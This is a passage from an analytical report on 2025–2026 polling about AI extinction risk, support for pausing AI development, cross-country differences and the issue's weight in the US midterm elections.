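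Verasight had asked a more balanced question in January 2024, telling people that some wanted to speed up AI to make lives better and economies richer, while others wanted to slow it down because of safety risks. In Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, 47% leaned towards slowing down, 24% leaned towards speeding up and 29% took neither side. The 47% is close to Public First's 48%, even though Verasight asked about the milder policy. The difference between about two-thirds and about half may therefore have more to do with whether people heard the other side's argument than with a change in opinion.

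### Rating several policies one at a time

In autumn 2025 the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its developers prove it safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development.

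These figures add up to 137% because people rated each approach separately. At least 37% of adults must have supported both a pause and slow development, although a company can't do both at once. Many of them probably meant they would be happy with anything more cautious than the current approach.

Some respondents even supported policies that contradict each other. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, but more of them supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach in that group, so at least a few must have supported both. The 64% therefore measures how many people find a pause acceptable, including those who would prefer something else.

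### When people can choose to slow down

From 24 to 27 September, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The other 23% gave no opinion or chose one of the two options that didn't involve stopping or slowing down.

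Support for a halt was thus 18 points lower than in Public First's poll less than two weeks earlier. If opinion was the same in both polls, about 18 of the 47 points for slowing down came from people who would have chosen a pause in Public First's poll, and the other 29 from people who would have chosen to continue or made no choice.

This calculation is rough, because the two pollsters recruited people differently and described a halt in different words. But a CBS News poll of 18 September similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

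The AI Policy Institute's June survey is a cleaner test because the same people compared the same policy with different alternatives. The policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which amounts to a pause. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the ban won 63% to 17% against no regulation but lost 21% to 66% against mandatory safety standards. So at least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban in the first comparison must have abandoned it in the second.

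The standards option was attractive because a voter could reasonably think its guardrails against AI-designed bioweapons and systems evading human control would deal with the danger without stopping anything. Researchers disagree about whether standards could do this, and a voter who doubted it would have had more reason to stay with the ban.

| Poll | What people could choose instead of a pause | Support for a pause |
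|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Opposing it | 68% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Opposing it | 67% |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Opposing it, with other policies rated separately | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Public First, September 2026 | Continuing for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slowing down, or two options without slowing | 30% |
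| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Between a fifth and a third of Americans seem to prefer a pause to every alternative. Another third or more will accept a pause if the only other choice is to carry on as before. Public First's 48% includes people from both groups.

The sponsors' interests don't explain this pattern well. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute both want more caution, and their surveys produced some of the highest figures for a pause. But the AI Policy Institute also published the lowest figure, which suited its argument that voters prefer mandatory standards to both a ban and no regulation. Politico, CBS News and Quinnipiac University don't campaign on AI, yet the 48% and the 30% from their polls are still far apart.

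### Is AI moving too fast?

Other pollsters ask about the speed of AI development without asking what anyone should do about it. Between 24 and 28 September, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

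Quinnipiac's poll, taken on almost the same days, found 77% in favour of slowing or stopping AI, 13 points more than the share who answered "too fast" in AP-NORC's poll. The answer options probably explain much of the gap. Two of Quinnipiac's four options were for a pace slower than the present one, compared with one of AP-NORC's three. Some people may also be content with the present pace but see no harm in a slower one.

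The share saying "too fast" has hardly changed during 2026. It was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, and YouGov found 65% around the start of June. So the September warnings don't seem to have persuaded many more people that AI is moving too fast, although they probably increased fear of extinction.

The polls are harder to compare because they recorded different shares of people without an opinion, 16% in Pew's sample and about 12% in YouGov's but only about 1% in AP-NORC's. Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was about 75% in both earlier polls and 65% in AP-NORC's. People who would have said "not sure" to Pew or YouGov probably told AP-NORC that the pace was about right, or even too slow, which only 1% or 2% had said earlier in the year. The news of September is unlikely to have made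 people more relaxed about the pace.

One September poll found a much lower figure. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported for the news site Semafor that half of 1,502 registered voters thought AI was moving too fast. The poll's sponsor had no obvious reason to want a low figure. It was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate in New York whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat.

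The difference between voters and all adults can't explain the gap. If a quarter of adults are unregistered, more than 100% of them would have to say "too fast" to raise the figure from 50% among voters to 64% among all adults. The wording, the answer options or how the pollsters found their respondents must account for most of the gap.

### A pause until when?

Pollsters also attach different conditions to a pause, which could determine whether it lasts a few months or forever. Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop until the safety of their systems "can be evaluated". If companies gave outside experts the access they needed, that pause could end fairly soon, even if the experts disliked what they found. Verasight's pause would end when stronger regulations were in place, which depends more on politicians than on science.

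The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute asked about a pause that lasts until someone proves AI safe. Nobody knows how to prove this for systems more capable than people, so the pause could last for decades. Public First's statement, as reported, included no condition for ending the pause. Some of the 48% may have meant a short break, and others may have read "good enough" as a reason never to build anything more powerful.

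Bryson Gillette's survey distinguished between people who want a permanent stop and those who want a halt until AI is safe. For "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, 17% said nobody should ever develop it, and 40% wanted a halt until it is safe and controllable. For "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds the best human performance, 30% said never and about 34% wanted to wait for safety. So nearly half of the people who wanted to stop superhuman AI wanted the stop to be permanent.

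The Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the 68% support for it can't show how many people would support either one alone. Someone who strongly favoured the ban might have accepted the pause because it came with the ban.

### Falling behind China

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has opposed slowing down AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage. As far as the reports show, Public First didn't mention China in either of its statements, and support for a pause might have been lower if it had named this drawback.

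Most voters still choose caution when pollsters mention competition with China. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that, when forced to choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing America's lead.

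The Fox News question was an easy test. Few people would say they oppose being careful, and a voter could choose the careful approach while believing the United States would stay ahead anyway. Change Research's question was harder because it stated the possible loss.

In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. TIME reports that 50% agreed, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. This is weaker evidence of support for slowing AI than it looks. Under the first option, the United States would be able to restrain China as well as itself, so people who chose it were not agreeing to lose ground to China.

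Most polls ask about safety and competition separately. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% considered it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Since 77% wanted to slow or stop AI development, at least 46% of adults held both views. They may think that the American lead is large enough to allow a slowdown, or that China would slow down too. Many have probably never considered whether the two goals conflict.

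How strongly people care about the competition depends on the question. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in July that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% considered it not too or not at all important. AP-NORC asked people to rate several goals for government policy. About 8 in 10 rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, but slightly less than half gave competing with China the same rating. At least 30% of adults therefore rated control as more important than competition, which suggests they would choose control if they had to pick one.

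These polls are good evidence that most Americans would accept stricter rules or slower progress even if the country lost some of its lead. They are much weaker evidence of support for a complete halt, because none of them asked people to choose between a pause and staying ahead of China. Support for a pause drops sharply when a milder policy is available, so it could also drop if pollsters mentioned the most obvious drawback, that China could get ahead.

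### Losing medical and other advances

The other main drawback of a pause is that it would delay or prevent whatever good AI would do. Public First's question partly covered this by mentioning significant benefits in the statement for continuing, and the pause still won by 17 points. But "significant benefits" is vague, and people might react differently to a delayed treatment for a disease that they or their relatives have.

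In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 60% said the same of competing with other countries. Yet 57% thought that nobody should develop such AI, or not until it is safe and controllable. At least 40% of adults must have held that view while also seeing cures as a good reason to develop it. They want the cures and are prepared to wait for them, or hope to get them from less powerful AI.

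Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a more direct test from the annual Axios Harris poll. In that poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, while 23% wanted them to develop it quickly, even if they make mistakes. Each option had a stated drawback, but the first also included getting it right, which nobody can guarantee. The choice was also about speed, and companies that develop AI slowly still produce breakthroughs eventually.

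Support is even higher for safety rules that might slow AI down. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and only 9% were opposed. That 86% is 56 points higher than the share who wanted companies to stop. In May, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a similar preference for protecting the public interest over promoting innovation. The drawback in these questions is a slower pace, which most Americans say they want anyway.

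### Why fewer people want a pause than see a risk

At least 15% of adults saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause. Those two answers can be consistent for several reasons, even though few people would board a plane that had a moderate risk of crashing.

Many of these people may want to slow AI down. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, so the gap disappeared when people could choose a milder policy. At least half of adults held both views.

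Others may be undecided. The 21% who chose neither of Public First's statements could include the whole 15%. The published figures don't prove that anyone who saw at least a moderate risk wanted to continue, although some very probably did.

People can also see a serious risk from AI and still want to continue developing it. Their decision depends on how much they think a pause would reduce the danger, and they can disagree about that even if they agree on how large the danger is. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 5%. If she thinks a worldwide pause would give researchers time to reduce it to 2%, she has a strong reason to support one. If she thinks only American companies would pause and less careful ones elsewhere would take the lead, she might expect the risk to rise to 6% and oppose the pause because she fears extinction.

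A few people may also think the benefits are worth the risk, particularly if they are old or ill and have less to lose from a distant catastrophe.

Only 37% of adults called extinction "almost certain" or a "significant" risk, so at least 11% wanted a pause without giving either answer. Some of them chose "moderate", but others may have wanted a pause to reduce different risks, such as job losses. In AP-NORC's poll, about as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

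## Results from the six countries

Public First polled adults online in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain from 13 to 15 September 2026, interviewing more than 2,000 people in each country. *IA avancée* (Levy, 2026) gives detailed results for France. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Molotov, 2026), an article for the Ukrainian news site Irta-fax, gives the lowest and highest national result on each question but doesn't identify the countries. No report gives exact figures for Canada, Britain, Germany or Spain.

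| Country | Sample | At least a moderate risk | Pause | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,064 | 63% | 48% | 31% |
| France | 2,094 | 62.3% | 48.3% | 33.4% |
| Canada | over 2,000 | no exact figure, close to France or higher | no figure | no figure |
| Britain | over 2,000 | no exact figure, close to France or higher | no figure | no figure |
| Germany | over 2,000 | no exact figure, clearly below France | no figure | no figure |
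| Spain | over 2,000 | no exact figure, clearly below France | no figure | no figure |
| Lowest and highest of the six | | 55% to 65% | 45.1% to 50.8% | 30.6% to 39.8% |

The descriptions in the risk column come from *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (Loupia, 2026). Loupia writes that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to see the risk, so the 55% must be the figure for Germany or Spain. The 65% must be the figure for Britain or Canada, since the American and French figures are lower. Molotov may have rounded both numbers, because he gives the other ranges to one decimal place.

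The six countries differ much more on the risk than on a pause. With samples of about 2,050 per country and a design effect of 1.6, each national figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If support for a pause were the same in all six countries, sampling error alone would produce a gap of 5.6 points or more between the highest and lowest figures about one time in 20. The actual gap was 5.7 points, so the true differences may be very small. The gap on risk was about 10 points, which is far too large to be due to chance.

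A pause was more popular than continuing in every country. The lowest support for a pause in any country was 5.3 points above the highest support for continuing, so a pause led by at least that much in each. Even a 5.3-point lead would be slightly more than chance could explain.

### France and the United States

The French results are very close to the American ones. In France, 49.2% of respondents thought that AI insiders who warn of catastrophe are sincere and 25.4% thought the warnings were marketing, compared with about half and 26% in the United States. The shares who saw at least a moderate risk differ by less than one percentage point.

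In France, 12.2% chose "almost certain", 23.5% "significant" and 26.6% "moderate". In the United States, the figures were 17%, 20% and 26%. Americans were more likely to choose "almost certain", by a margin larger than the roughly 3 points that chance could explain. But the two strongest answers together come to 36% in France and 37% in the United States, so the two publics may be equally worried, with Americans more willing to choose the strongest answer.

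Americans were also more likely than people in the other five countries to choose "almost certain". Molotov reports an average of 12% across the six countries, so the other five must average about 11%. His average probably counts each country equally. An average by population would be about 14%, because more than half of the people in the six countries are American.

Molotov describes these respondents as agreeing that humanity "will almost certainly be destroyed". Like Sputnik's paraphrase, this wording makes the answer a forecast, but both are translations and may not follow the original question closely.

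Political differences look smaller in France than in the United States, where the gap between Harris and Trump voters was 14 points. Support for a pause was 55.8% among voters for the left-wing alliance Nouveau Front populaire, 50.6% among voters for the centrist Ensemble and 48.4% among voters for the far-right Rassemblement national. If each group had about 350 people, chance could account for the whole 7-point range.

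Support in all three French groups was above the national figure of 48.3%, so it must have been lower among everyone else, a group that includes people who didn't vote.

### Less worry, but nearly as much support for a pause

People in the least worried country, either Germany or Spain, were noticeably less worried than the French or Americans but not much less willing to pause AI. There, 55% saw at least a moderate risk and at least 45.1% wanted a pause, a gap of at most 10 points. The gap was 15 points in the United States, 14 in France and at least 14 in the most worried country.

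One possible reason is that the pause statement called AI already "good enough". Users who are happy with AI and see little danger in it could agree with that. Spaniards may fit this description, because they use AI a lot and like it more than most of their neighbours do.

People may also want a pause for reasons unrelated to extinction. In August 2025, YouGov surveyed nine Western countries, including all six in the Public First poll. The most common view in each country, held by between 45% and 66% of respondents, was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. Worry about jobs could keep support for a pause near half even where fewer people fear extinction.

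Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, so people in countries such as Germany might also be more willing to favour a pause because they don't expect many of their own companies to lose business. This explanation fits France less well, because respondents there were reluctant to fall behind.

Public First asked whether people would accept their country falling behind in exchange for safer and more responsible AI. In France, 42.6% would accept this and 40.2% would not, according to Levy. In Britain and Canada, about 53% would accept it. Support for a pause did not exceed 50.8% in any country, so more Britons and Canadians accepted falling behind than wanted a pause. In France, more people wanted a pause than accepted falling behind, and at least 6% of adults wanted a pause but did not accept falling behind.

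Those two answers are consistent if people imagine that every country would pause together. As reported, Public First didn't specify in its pause statement who would take part. To answer the question about falling behind, people had to consider a disadvantage to their own country, and the French were about 10 points less willing to accept it than the British and Canadians. Among the French, 50.3% of men refused to let France fall behind, compared with 31% of women.

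The presence of Mistral, a French company that builds its own large AI models, may not explain the French answer, since Canada has Cohere and Canadians were among the most willing to fall behind. National pride or concern about dependence on American technology might matter more, though the poll can't test either.

### Would more experience of AI reduce the worry?

Levy quotes Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American organisation that promotes new technologies. Chilson sees the results as a typical technology panic, in which people fear a technology they have little experience of. In every country except Spain, at least a third of adults rarely or never used AI. In France, 22% never used it and another 14.2% used it less than a few times a month.

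Spain fits his argument, since it had the most users and was one of the two less worried countries. Germany fits it less well. In a separate survey of Western countries, YouGov found that 45% of Germans never used AI to help with their work, about the same as in Italy and one of the highest shares it reported. If experience calms people, it isn't clear why Germans would be calmer than the French.

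Young French adults don't support Chilson's argument either. Only 4.8% of those aged 18 to 24 never used AI, yet 55.3% wanted a pause, more than in any other age group. The sample probably included only about 200 of them, so their lead over the national figure could be due to chance. But their answers give no sign that frequent use makes people less cautious. YouGov's finding that frequent AI users in the United States were the most worried about extinction also counts against his argument.

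A pattern across countries can easily differ from the pattern among people within a country. Spaniards may use AI more because they already like it, or because of a third factor, such as the age of the workforce. Six countries are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### English-speaking countries and continental Europe

Other international surveys have found a divide between English-speaking countries and continental Europe. In YouGov's nine-country study, 25% to 28% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 49% in Spain. In Britain and the United States, 38% to 39% viewed AI unfavourably and 25% favourably, while 21% of Spaniards viewed it unfavourably and 37% favourably.

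*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports much the same divide in a survey of nearly 14,000 people by the pollster Mandate. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Dessewffy published the results on 9 September, before Public First's poll, so that month's warnings did not cause the divide.

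Public First's results fit this pattern in Spain, Germany, the United States, Britain and Canada, but not in France, where views on extinction resembled those in the English-speaking countries. The French weren't especially hostile to AI in Mandate's survey, and 44% of them were neutral or had no opinion about its merits.

France had about the same share of "moderate" answers as the United States, so any tendency of people undecided about AI to choose the middle of the scale can't explain why the French total was so high.

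Public First's earlier survey of 15 countries is a better clue. GZERO Media reported in June that the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of views on whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by France, Britain and Germany. France was already closer to the English-speaking countries in that survey. Its question was about the future, as extinction questions are, while Mandate's was about effects people already see. Alternatively, Public First may have recruited unusually gloomy French respondents in both surveys, for example by using the same panel.

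Dessewffy suggests that continental Europeans are less negative because Europe isn't leading the AI race, has seen less conflict over data centres and has not yet had a wave of job losses. These are plausible reasons for milder views of AI's present effects, but they don't explain as well why Germans and Spaniards are less worried about extinction, which would affect them as much as anyone. Their lower figures may instead reflect a general attitude to AI that affects all their answers, as seems to happen among American Democrats.

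Germans seem to have become more positive about AI before 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites surveys by the polling firm Ipsos in which the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 points in Germany between 2022 and 2025. But it also rose by 10 points in France, so this trend can't explain why the two countries differ on the risk of extinction.

Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons were nervous about products and services that use AI, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries, and 29% were excited, compared with an average of 51%. A YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Quinnipiac University got almost the same result, 73%, when it asked Americans a similarly mild question in September.

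YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026 after the warnings, reports that worry had grown in Britain. So the warnings probably raised concern there as well as in the United States, and some of Public First's British result may reflect that increase.

### Other polls in Germany and France

From 11 to 14 September, YouGov asked 2,161 eligible voters in Germany whether they would support a temporary halt to especially powerful AI if experts seriously doubted that the risks could be controlled. *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026) reports that 64% were in favour and 20% against. That is at least 13 points more support than Public First found in Germany over nearly the same days.

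YouGov's question included a strong reason to agree and, as reported, no argument for continuing. It also described a halt that would happen only if experts were alarmed. As in the American polls, support for a pause depended heavily on how the question presented it.

The two pollsters' findings may also conflict on how support for a halt varies with age. Support tended to be higher among older Germans in YouGov's poll, but was highest among the youngest adults in Public First's French sample. Because the countries and questions differ, neither pattern can be assumed to hold across Europe.

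In November, Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, reported in *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) that just under half of Germans feared AI could wipe out humanity. Public First's German result was higher, at least 55%, but "fear" is a stronger word than "moderate risk", and two months had passed. Most Germans also told Bitkom they saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, and 92% wanted an emergency off switch for every AI system.

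In France, the AI safety organisation CeSIA reports in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* that 75% feared losing control of some AI systems and only 8% wanted to speed AI up. Public First found that 33.4% wanted to continue developing more powerful AI. Most of them probably want development to continue at its current pace or more slowly.

### Does "moderate" mean the same in every language?

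To compare countries, Public First had to translate words that are vague even in English. Levy gives the French answers as "modéré", "important" and "quasi certain". If these were the words on the questionnaire, "important" may not match "significant" exactly. The German version could have used "mäßig" for "moderate", which can suggest middling or unimpressive, or "mittel", which means medium. A German who found "mäßig" too weak would choose a stronger answer, and one who found it too strong would choose "very small". The reports don't give the German or Spanish wording.

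According to Molotov, the share choosing "moderate" averaged 25.8% across the six countries, very close to the American and French figures. This makes a large problem with the translation of that word less likely. But a high share in one country could have offset a low share in another, and a poor translation of "significant" would not show up in this average.

Even with perfect translations, people in some countries tend to choose the ends of a scale, while people in others avoid them. The difference between Americans and the French on "almost certain" seems to reflect this habit. Combining the three strongest answers removes some of the effect, but not for people who hesitate between "moderate" and "very small".

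A pollster could measure these differences by asking everyone to rate a few chances of disaster, such as one in fifty and one in three, on the same scale. If Germans called one in fifty "very small" and the French called it "moderate", language would explain part of the gap. Asking for a percentage would also help, although many people struggle with very small probabilities.

The panels are another possible cause of national differences. Public First recruited people online in every country, but panel members in Spain may differ from the general public in different ways than those in the United States do. The stated margin of error of 2.2 points for each country does not include this kind of bias. A bias of 4 points upwards in France and 4 points downwards in Germany would produce most of the reported gap between them.

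The poll ran in all six countries over the same three days, so later events can't explain the differences between them. But respondents had not necessarily heard the same news. Coxon, Amodei and their companies are American, and the story may have reached fewer people in Spain than in Britain.

### How much of the world do the results cover?

The six countries are all rich and Western, and together they have about 650 million people, roughly 8% of the world's population. None is in Asia, Africa or Latin America. The results support the claim that majorities in these countries saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity in mid-September 2026, but they can't be generalized to the whole world.

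The choice of countries probably also made the results gloomier. The September poll covered the five most pessimistic of the 15 countries in Public First's June survey, plus Spain, which wasn't in the June survey. In June, Nigeria had the most positive balance of views about AI's effect on society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

Gallup found a similar pattern. A week after Public First's interviews, Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. In 25 countries, most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. The questions Chalfant describes were about feelings and everyday effects, so the results don't show whether the rest of the world fears extinction from AI.

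The same countries can also look much less enthusiastic when the question is different. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, including several in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Futurism reported that no more than 30% of adults in any of them were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. Pew's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", takes many mildly positive people out of the "excited" group. Brazil was among the most concerned countries in Pew's survey but among the most optimistic in Public First's.

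Asking Public First's question in poorer countries would raise new problems. Pew interviewed people by phone in most of the rich countries but face to face in Brazil, India and Indonesia, among others. An online panel in India would miss people without internet access, and people may answer an interviewer at the door differently from how they answer online. Many people in poorer countries would also know little about AI. About half of adults in countries such as Germany and France had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% and 12% in two of the poorer countries, so many more people there might answer "don't know" or form an opinion on the spot.

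Headlines tend to leave out these difficulties. For instance, *L'IA a gagné les marchés* (Putois, 2026) relies on a seven-country poll by the consultancy FGS Global when it describes AI as losing world opinion.

Bitkom's German results show that people's views on extinction can't be inferred from their general optimism about AI, so a pollster would have to ask for the missing answers directly. Nigerians who expect AI to improve their society, for example, may also see a moderate risk of catastrophe.

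## Whether the worry affects priorities and votes

Most voters who think AI is likely to end humanity don't rank AI among their top issues. In late May and early June 2026, The Argument asked registered voters whether extinction from AI was likely and which two issues mattered most to them. While 27% called extinction likely, only 6% put AI in their top two, and 25% called extinction likely but didn't choose AI as a top issue.

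By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, which is 7% of those who expected extinction. Another 4% put AI in their top two without expecting extinction, which is about 5% of those who didn't expect it. Rounding or chance could explain the difference, so voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority. About two-thirds of all voters who made AI a priority didn't think extinction was likely.

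The magazine's headline goes too far in saying that the 25% "don't care". Someone who ranks AI third, behind prices and healthcare, cares about it but would not be counted in the 6%. The interviews also ended six weeks before the first of the summer's break-ins became public.

### Rankings after September

No pollster appears to have repeated The Argument's pair of questions since the September warnings, but other polls ranked AI well below the leading issues. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years and that the share naming it reached a new high in early October. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), written for Gallup, reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*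 (2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that 3% of voters in an October NBC News poll called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. That figure could leave out a few people whose main fear was extinction, since they might not have chosen an answer about data centres. It seems unlikely to leave out many, given how much of the public named prices.

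Questions about AI alone produce far higher figures. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. In a 2023 survey described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 72% agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world today.

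| Source | What people had to say about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harbath | A plan for AI regulation and job protection is essential or important | 81% |
| *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* | AI safety is one of the world's most important issues | 72% |
| The Argument | AI is one of their top two issues | 6% |
| Reason, on the NBC News poll | AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3% |

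Ranking issues makes people choose some over others, as voting does, so the 3% and 6% figures are a better guide to how much AI matters in an election. The higher figures can still help a candidate, because they suggest that few voters would object to a plan for AI.

### Experiments with frightening headlines

The best experimental evidence on extinction warnings comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists tested whether such warnings raise concern about catastrophe and whether, as critics often claim, they draw attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

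The researchers ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were split evenly between Americans and Britons. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

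The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The last column gives the probability, corrected for the number of comparisons, that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
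| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
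| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 on the five-point scale, or 7% of its range, and only about half that percentage on the ten-point scale. Five headlines are little exposure compared with the coverage of September 2026, so the experiments can't show how much that coverage changed people's views.

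There is little sign that the warnings distracted participants from immediate harms. The only clear evidence of distraction was a drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of those harms, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study in arguing that one worry about AI usually adds to the others. Similarly, Travis M. found that people who worried about one problem with AI tended to worry about the rest.

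Ratings are an easy test to pass, though, because a participant can raise one without lowering another. Legislators have limited time and funders have limited money, so warnings could still crowd out other work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point and contrasts the Zurich result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

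A live event can have a larger effect than headlines. At the Harvard talk on extinction in March 2026, Kestin and Soares found that the audience's average estimate of the risk rose from about 51% to 57%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But the study compared the same 89 people before and after the talk, with no control group. Soares, who gave the talk, had an interest in the result because he is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on this risk. He and Kestin acknowledge that social pressure may have raised the later answers.

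Changing people's opinions may also do little to change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people to change their views or to act, for instance by signing a real petition or giving money. The chatbots succeeded at both, but the study found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. If the same is true of news coverage, a warning that raises fear of extinction might not win votes for a candidate who promises to prevent it.

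### Warnings from AI leaders and a real break-in

The research firm Engagious tested political messages about AI on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

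In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe: government testing of AI systems for risks, mandatory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, tighter export controls on AI chips, state safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres. Several of these would help with problems unrelated to extinction, so people had other reasons to like them. Nearly everyone also seems to have supported the policies, so worry about catastrophe could have raised support only slightly.

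In the first script, Engagious told participants to take the catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants hadn't heard of. Many were horrified, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

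This suggests that a real incident persuades people who distrust warnings from executives. The evidence is weak, though, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. The second version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that it is dehumanising. The firm doesn't give the number of participants, the size of any effect or the name of a sponsor. Its advice on building a "compelling narrative" for safety rules suggests that the client wanted them.

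The tests also came before Amodei called for a slowdown. Conservatives might find an executive more convincing when he proposes limits on his own company, although in September only about half of Americans thought AI leaders believed their own warnings.

### Data centres in the midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was far more prominent than in any earlier American election. Most of the argument about AI was over data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Local ballots included 41 measures on data centres, mostly bans, moratoriums or zoning restrictions. Opponents of data centres won all but two of these votes according to Reason, or all but one according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

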